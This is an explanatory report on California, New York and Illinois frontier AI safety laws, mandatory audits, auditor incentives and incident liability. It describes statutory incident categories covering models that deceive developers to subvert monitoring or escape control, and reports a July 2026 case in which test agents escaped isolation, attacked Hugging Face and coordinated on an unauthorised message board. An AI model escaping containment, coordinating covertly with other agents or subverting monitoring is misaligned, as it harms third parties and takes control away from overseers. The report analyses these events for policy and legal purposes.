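# Mandatory audits and incident liability for AI developers: what penalties do to a developer that breaks the rules

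## The two levers, the developers they cover, and what a race is

Mandatory audits and incident liability are two legal ways to limit the harm advanced AI systems could do. A mandatory audit is a legally required examination, by an outside party, of whether an AI developer has kept to its safety duties. Incident liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, or to fix a danger, after a system causes an incident. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for the companies that train the most capable models. Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require annual outside audits of these companies, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws cover few companies. The trade publication The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must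 register with New York by 1 January 2027.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

A government that wants a company to take care can act before or after harm occurs. Beforehand, it can require audits, reports and a published safety framework (a document in which the company states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk), and it can punish a breach even if nobody has been harmed. Afterwards, it can hold the company liable and make it pay for the harm. Liability also works in advance, though less directly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

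The usual starting point for choosing between these levers is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. Shavell later set out the mechanism behind it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected costs equal that sum and it chooses the socially best level of care. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard correctly, the company meets it and again takes the socially best level of care.

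The amount of risky activity differs, because a company that has met the negligence standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen and so engages in the activity more than it should. For an AI developer, the amount of activity would be how many models it trains and how widely it releases them.

All this assumes that the injurer pays for the harm it causes. Two of the four conditions in Shavell's 1984 comparison concern that assumption, and both favour rules set in advance. The first is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that sum give it no further reason to take care. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay its damages in full judgment-proof. The second is that a company may never face a suit, because victims do not know who harmed them or cannot prove the connection. When a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, for instance, the harm reaches the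 victim through the attacker. In the notation above, a strictly liable company that owns w and faces a successful suit with probability q will minimise x + q·p(x)·min(h, w). Suppose, purely for illustration, that an incident does $10 billion of harm, that the developer can pay $2 billion, and that a suit succeeds half the time. The developer then weighs its precautions against expected damages of $1 billion per incident, a tenth of the harm.

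Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage when the company understands the danger better than officials do. That tends to be the case with AI, because a developer knows its own models better than a state office does, although a government may know more about some dangers, such as biological weapons. The remaining condition, administrative cost, ordinarily favours liability too. Lawsuits are expensive, but only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors even in years without one. The difference matters less here because there are so few companies to supervise, and New York and Illinois charge the cost of their schemes to the large developers themselves.

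Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraint. In a companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither lever is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers who might escape suit or full payment have less reason to take care. These results come from economic models of accidents in general, so applying them to AI is an inference. It is strongest for the largest harms, where damages are most likely to exceed what any company owns.

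The three state laws belong almost entirely to the first lever. They penalise developers for failing to publish, report or keep promises, but do not set damages for harm. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right to sue over violations. But all three acts preserve rights and remedies under other law, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, subject to the difficulties that Shavell's conditions describe.

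### Which developers the laws cover

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template, which their definitions support. A foundation model is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model when its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

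The duties focus on catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

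A critical safety incident is the event that a developer must report. All three statutes give the same four cases:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
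- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case requires no actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses, meaning incidents that did little harm but showed that much greater harm was possible. California's separate whistleblower chapter is slightly broader and includes weight theft that leads only to property damage.

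### What the three laws require, and who enforces them

California's law came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, contains nearly all of the duties that the other two states adopted. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that apply at each threshold, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

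Some duties also apply to smaller frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines for other incidents vary, as do some of the related procedures.

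| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
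| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that waits to finish its own investigation risks reporting late. Illinois uses the same test.

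In each state the attorney general must go to court to recover the main civil penalties, which are at most a few million dollars per violation. The agencies that receive the reports have a much smaller role in punishment. In New York and Illinois they can impose a modest daily penalty on a developer that fails to register. New York has done the most to prepare. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

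The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. The most demanding obligation is to follow the safety framework, which the developer writes itself. This is sensible, because the state does not have to work out which precautions suit a model that only the developer understands. However, a developer with a vague framework has less to violate than one with a precise framework, and a developer can revise an inconvenient commitment before breaking it, provided it publishes a justification.

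The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in stages. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The provisions on transparency reports, incident reports and false statements have no date of their own, so they appear to begin with the act as a whole, which Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both date to 1 January 2027. Published accounts that give a single start date are therefore only partly right. The Paypers reported that the New York and Illinois regimes both start at the beginning of 2027 and did not mention a later date for audits, while the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported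 that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

### A race, and three developers in it

A race is a competition in which being first, or staying ahead, brings a large prize, so a competitor that delays can lose a lot. Two bakeries on one street compete, but they are not in a race, because neither loses much by installing a new oven a month after the other. Two laboratories seeking a patent on the same drug are in a race, because the one that files second may get nothing. Frontier AI is somewhere between these cases. A developer that releases its model second can still sell it, but it may have lost customers, investors and researchers, and some people in the field expect the leader's eventual prize to be far larger than that.

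Races matter to safety law because complying with it takes time. All three statutes require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a review goes badly, a developer that follows its framework may have to delay the release. How much it loses by waiting depends on what its rivals are doing, and a legislature that fixes a penalty in dollars cannot know that amount in advance.

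The first of three hypothetical developers in such a race complies. It pays for staff, reports and (in Illinois) auditors, and it accepts any delay its own framework imposes. Complying here means keeping to the statute and to its published commitments, which is some evidence of safe conduct but no guarantee.

Another developer breaks the law. It may skip a safety test it promised in its framework, conceal an incident or mislead the public about its precautions. It saves time or money but risks a penalty.

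Some developers fall outside the law. A developer's model may be below the computing threshold. The developer may have no connection with the state, since New York's act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Or it may be too new to have much revenue. The $500 million test is based on the previous year's revenue, not capital, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model without being required to have a safety framework. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

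Arguments about races often fail to distinguish developers that break the law from developers the law doesn't cover, though the two require different remedies. A larger penalty or a better audit can deter violations by covered developers. Neither affects a developer outside the law, and if compliance takes time, strict enforcement could even improve that developer's relative position. Bringing it under the rules would require wider coverage or an agreement between governments.

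### From duty to response

For the developers the law does reach, five steps separate a rule from any change in conduct: duty, detection, finding, penalty and response. Suppose a large developer releases a model without running a test its framework promises. The duty exists because the statute binds the developer to its framework. Detection requires someone outside the decision to learn of the omission, whether an auditor, an employee who speaks up or an official who reads an incident report. A finding requires the attorney general to bring a civil action and persuade a court, or to obtain a settlement. The amount of the penalty then depends on the severity of the violation.

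Enforcement can fail at any step, so the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the state imposes and collects it. If the state detects half of all violations and wins half of the cases it detects, a developer that cares only about money will treat a penalty as worth a quarter of its stated amount. Liability for harm works similarly, except that a case usually starts with an injury, which the claimant has to trace to the developer.

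The developer decides how to respond. It may restore the test, or pay and carry on as before. It may also fight the case for years, rewrite its framework so that the same conduct no longer breaks a promise, or withdraw the model from the state.

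## How a mandatory audit works and what a bad audit costs

The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 should make violations easier to detect. How much the auditor is likely to find, and the consequences of a bad finding, depend on details in the Illinois General Assembly's act. Published summaries state some of these details too broadly.

### The Illinois audit step by step

The developer chooses its auditor. The act does not provide for a state list of approved firms, let the state veto the choice, or ever require the developer to change auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires specialists could qualify, as could a small research organisation. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for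 the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest, leaves open whether an auditor may sell the developer other services, and does not address the auditor's hope of being hired again the next year.

The audit required by Illinois SB 315 covers only one section of the act, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries for the state and truthful statements. The duties to report incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore examine whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but would not have to check whether it told the state about an incident within 72 hours. Most descriptions of the audit suggest a broader scope. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's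 *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe a check on compliance with the act's obligations generally.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, keep the contents confidential and make few notes or copies. These rules are reasonable because a leaked description of how to get around a safeguard could do real damage, but they slow the auditor down and leave it with less evidence to cite if somebody later disputes its conclusions. The act's access requirement covers only materials and does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview employees or run its own tests on a model, so both may depend on what the developer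 agrees to in the contract.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the act does not define. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

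An audit report can leave out minor departures from the developer's framework, so much depends on which departures the auditor considers material. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having two outside groups test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but uses only one. A strict auditor would list this as a material deviation, while a more lenient one who was satisfied with the quality of the single test might leave it out and report substantial compliance.

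Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version on the same grounds. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to hand one over. The attorney general would probably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

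The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. Developers must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028, and the 30 days run only from the day the report arrives. The first published reports could therefore appear late in 2028 or even in 2029.

### Which failures the state can punish

The act lists the failures for which a large developer can face a civil penalty. A bad audit report is not one of them, but the conduct that led to it may be.

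| What happens | Consequence under the Illinois act |
|---|---|
| The developer does not have an independent audit performed | Civil penalty |
| The developer does not publish the report or send it to the state | Civil penalty |
| The auditor finds that the developer broke its own framework | Civil penalty for the breach, if the attorney general sues and proves it |
| The auditor finds that the developer misled the public about its compliance | Civil penalty for the statement, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
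| The auditor finds weak internal controls | A record in the report, unless the framework promised stronger ones |
| The developer ignores the auditor's recommendations | None |
| The auditor misses a serious breach | None for the auditor |

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, but the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework, and severity affects only the amount. A developer with a clean report could therefore still owe a penalty for a small breach. But an attorney general with limited staff seems unlikely to pursue a breach that the auditor thought too minor to mention.

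### What a bad report costs

Part of the work of an audit comes before it begins. Cooley advises developers to start preparing well before their first audit, because governance structures that can withstand one take a long time to design and launch. It also recommends keeping consistent records of model evaluations, safety tests, risk assessments and responses to incidents. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit. A bad report adds the work of fixing what the auditor found, and much of that would fall to the safety staff who also have to clear the next model. However, the act allows a developer to launch a model during an audit or the day after a damning report, so any delay comes from diverted staff or the developer's own framework.

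Publication lets customers and investors see the findings. Cooley expects outside verification to increase their confidence, among other benefits, and a report listing material deviations would presumably reduce it. A hospital group choosing between two models could ask the developer with the worse report for an explanation before signing a contract. The comparison would be rough, though, because each auditor measures its client against that client's own framework. A developer that made demanding promises and broke one could look worse than a developer that promised little.

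The report could do more damage in a later lawsuit. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations, enforcement actions and litigation. It suggests that developers review how the audit is affected by legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. An ordinary negligence claim depends on what the developer knew and whether its precautions were reasonable. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer is not monitoring its model for cyberattacks as promised, and in September an attacker uses the model for a cyberattack. The victim then has a dated document showing that the developer knew of the gap. The report's exemption from public-records requests would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

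The remaining cost is exposure to fines. Cooley says audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators because they expose unresolved risks and differences between written policy and actual practice. A candid report makes a violation easier to detect and, because it explains the deviation, easier to prove. If audits raised the state's detection rate from 50 to 90 percent and its success rate in court from 50 to 70 percent, the expected penalty would rise from 25 to 63 percent of the stated amount.

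All of these costs except preparation are higher when the audit report is more candid. A developer that cares mainly about cost therefore has a reason to look for an auditor who finds little.

### Outside scrutiny in California, Europe and Washington

California instead regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first (text and drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The sponsor's press release, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. However, the law explicitly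 does not require developers to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. One version made certification an affirmative defence, which a developer could have used to defeat a claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified model. A later version created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, leaving the victim to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, and is not conclusive. The developer can show the audit to a jury, but the victim can argue that it missed the danger. Liability therefore deters developers more than it would have under the drafts, but they have less reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires.

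The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), governs the auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit, meaning one that assesses the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, without registering with the agency. Its independence rules are much more specific than those in Illinois:

- an auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the developer;
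- an individual may not negotiate for a job with the developer while working on the audit;
- an auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

A registered auditor must also report the limits of its work, including gaps in the evidence or access it received, and keep its records for at least ten years. Certified accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. Auditors must list the California laws they work under, which suggests that an audit done only for Illinois would fall outside the scheme.

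Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. These evaluators examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, which doesn't establish whether its model is dangerous.

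At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page document with four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. A developer could ignore the Accord without breaking any law. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question also applies to Illinois.

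"Independent audit" can thus mean anything from a week spent reading documents to a permanent presence inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to separate these cases, which Brundage and colleagues define in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At Level 1, an auditor examines particular systems with limited time and access, much as the better outside testers do today. Higher levels give the auditor more time and access and a wider view of the company. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between states. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most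 advanced developers.

The Illinois act does not require any particular level of assurance. Its audit covers a company's internal controls, not just tests of a single system, but the act guarantees the auditor access only to materials. If reports stated their level of assurance, readers could tell whether "substantially complied" meant that the auditor had verified the developer's account or mainly accepted it.

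### The developer's own yardstick, and the months between audits

Because each developer writes its own framework, a developer with a vague one can pass its audit more easily. If one developer promises to withhold any model that gives meaningful help with a chemical weapon, another promises only to consider appropriate measures, and both release such a model, the second could still receive a clean report. The act limits this problem a little by requiring a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can object if those parts are missing, but not if the thresholds are too high. California's auditor rules have the same limit where the test is whether a company has followed its internal safety standards.

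A mandatory audit could still show whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Developers have published such promises for years, and no outsider has had a right to check them. But an audit verifies honesty and diligence, so a clean report is not evidence that a model is safe.

Annual audits can also come late, because no outsider has to check a new model's transparency report until the next audit. If a developer releases a model every quarter and its auditor reports in December, customers may have used the year's first model for most of a year before anyone independent examines how the developer cleared it for release. Auditors are also likely to have more work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

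According to Cooley's summary, Vietnam's AI law instead requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. This closes the gap, but every release then has to wait for an outsider, and that delay is what a developer in a race would most want to avoid. A compromise would be to audit the release process once a year and examine a few releases as they happen, chosen without warning.

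### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many of its polluting plants to submit environmental audits every year, and each plant traditionally hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the existing system, as a control group. For the others, chosen at random, they changed several things at once:

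- the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plant no longer controlled the money;
- independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Audits under the old system were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that is hard to explain as careless measurement. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not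 simply due to better auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. This result matters most for AI policy because it shows better information leading to better conduct. But the reductions depended on a regulator that could order a plant to close, a far heavier sanction than the civil penalties in Illinois.

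Illinois has adopted none of the four changes, and its audit looks much more like Gujarat's old system than the new one. Illinois does forbid tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but an auditor who receives a fixed fee from the developer still depends on that developer for the next contract. A central pool for paying auditors would not be hard to set up, since Illinois already charges large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running the act.

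Random assignment and repeat checks would be harder to use in frontier AI. Gujarat had many plants and a supply of qualified auditors, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few firms that know the subject. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. Whether a developer took adequate care over a model's cyberattack skills is partly a matter of judgement, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Repeat checks would work best on factual points, such as whether a promised test took place and whether the report gave its result correctly. The experiment also combined its changes, so it cannot show how much any one of them would achieve alone.

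### Paying auditors for vigilance

If the state took over paying auditors, it would have to choose a rule for how to pay them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines the options using evolutionary game theory, which mathematically models players who gradually copy the most successful strategy. In the model, AI companies act safely or unsafely, private auditors decide how much effort to put into detecting unsafe behavior, and a government sets the auditors' rewards.

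The paper finds that the obvious way to pay auditors, a bounty for catching a company behaving unsafely, can easily fail because companies adapt to their auditors. They behave well under a vigilant auditor, who then catches nobody and earns nothing, and they cut corners under a lax one. Making an effort becomes a losing strategy for auditors and dies out. It recommends "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government pays the auditor unless it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

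A simplified version assumes that a careful auditor notices every violation, and that companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful. Let g be the reward, c the extra cost of a careful audit, and d the chance that a careless auditor notices a violation. Under a bounty, the careful auditor has no violations to find and loses c, while the careless one earns dg on average. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor except those whose misses it discovers. If it discovers a miss with probability s, the careful auditor earns g − c and the careless one earns g − s(1 − d)g on average, so a careful audit is more profitable when s(1 − d)g is greater than c. With a reward of $1 million, an extra cost of $300,000 and a 20 percent chance that a careless auditor notices a violation, the government has to discover more than 37.5 percent of misses, which still requires something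 like Gujarat's repeat visits.

An auditor in Illinois receives the same fee however carefully it looks, and the act sets no consequences for an auditor that misses a problem. California's register comes closer to the recommended rule, since an auditor that breaks the standards can lose its right to sell covered audits and all the income from them. But the agency acts on reports of misconduct and does not have to re-examine any audits itself, so s may be low. *Both Eyes Open* is a theoretical paper and has no data on real AI auditors. Its warning about bounties deserves attention mainly because the mechanism requires only that companies know how thorough their auditor is, and a company that chose its own auditor will usually know this.

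### The objection that standards do not exist yet

Business groups have objected that such laws come too early. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee considering an earlier draft of California's AB 1405 that the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality. Bennett argued that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Her objection applies at least as strongly to Illinois, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning for company accounts, but a much less settled one for frontier model safety. A developer could pay for an expensive audit and learn little from it, or receive a bad report because its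 auditor applied a test that no other auditor uses.

An Illinois auditor can check a good deal before there is a scientific standard for measuring catastrophic risk. It can establish whether the developer carried out a test, whether the responsible executive saw the result and whether the public summary matches the internal record. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem when the auditor assesses whether mitigations work. Disclosure helps there, and both states require some. Illinois auditors must publish their methods through the report, subject to redaction, and California's legislature amended AB 1405 to make auditors document their claims about their own protocols.

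The industry is also divided. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with all three state laws. This suggests that at least one leading developer considers the audit bearable. It is weaker evidence that the audit will be demanding, since a company might also endorse a requirement because it expects to meet it easily or prefers a few similar state laws to many different ones.

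Delaying mandatory audits would give standards time to develop, but auditors also learn what a useful standard contains by doing audits. California's agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it has until 1 January 2028 to produce its criteria. The Illinois audit duty begins the same day, so the first auditors will probably have to choose their methods before seeing the criteria in use.

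## How an incident becomes a legal claim, and when damages fall short of the harm

Liability begins with an incident, whereas an auditor looks for broken promises before anyone gets hurt. The incident that has drawn the most legal attention took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

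The attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, but there are no reports of injuries. It was closer to a near miss, since agents with the same skills might have broken into a hospital. What the developer pays for such an event depends on what a claimant can prove and what a court can award.

### Negligence

A company in Hugging Face's position would probably consider a negligence claim first. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on a congressional discussion of rogue agents, lists the four elements of negligence: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

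People generally owe a duty of care to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers, and a developer testing a model that can hack computers can foresee that the model would endanger other companies if it escaped. The duty is narrower when the loss is purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost during a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured them or their property. Hugging Face could argue that the attack damaged its property. A start-up that lost a week's sales because a hosting service was offline would have a weaker case. Much of the harm from a large cyberattack would be purely financial loss of this kind.

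To show a breach, the claimant has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. They also consider what other companies do, but following industry practice doesn't rule out negligence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. Similarly, a developer could be negligent even if its rivals test their models just as carelessly.

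Causation is fairly simple in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack and no customer had asked for it. The panel that Keith describes expected more difficulty when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model. The developer can then blame somebody else. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the legal information site Humanoid Liability. The law leaves other defences in place, and the victim still has to prove the four elements.

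Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey examined how these rules would apply to very large harms in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for the research institute RAND. They concluded that developers face considerable exposure under existing law, particularly if they build or release models without following the industry's leading safety practices. They also found substantial uncertainty, because courts have little experience applying these doctrines to AI and the doctrines vary between states. A developer may therefore hope that a novel claim will fail, but it can't be sure that any given precaution will protect it.

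### Claims without proof of negligence

Under strict liability, even a careful defendant pays for the harm it causes. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and have been slow to add new ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous when a model causes catastrophic harm. The developer would then owe compensation even if the victim did not prove a defect. Smaller incidents, like the attack on Hugging Face, would remain under the ordinary rules.

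Product liability is also strict in principle, but the claimant has to show that the product was defective. A design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and a claimant arguing about alternatives can end up having to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case. The claim must also concern a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide in which the court ruled that a chatbot app could count as a product and let a claim over its design proceed. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product liability standards to AI developers nationwide.

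Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safe streets or clean water. A state can bring the claim before any particular person suffers a loss, and can ask the court to order the defendant to end the danger. Claimants can pursue several routes at once. Stone's example, a lawsuit against the company behind the Grok chatbot over sexualised fake images, combines negligence, several forms of product liability and public nuisance in one complaint.

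| Route | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty after an attack like the one on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and damage | Recovering purely financial losses; proving which precaution was missing |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity that caused the harm | Persuading a court to add AI testing to the list |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused the harm | The developer was testing the agents, not selling them |
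| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a public right | Extending an old doctrine to software |

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

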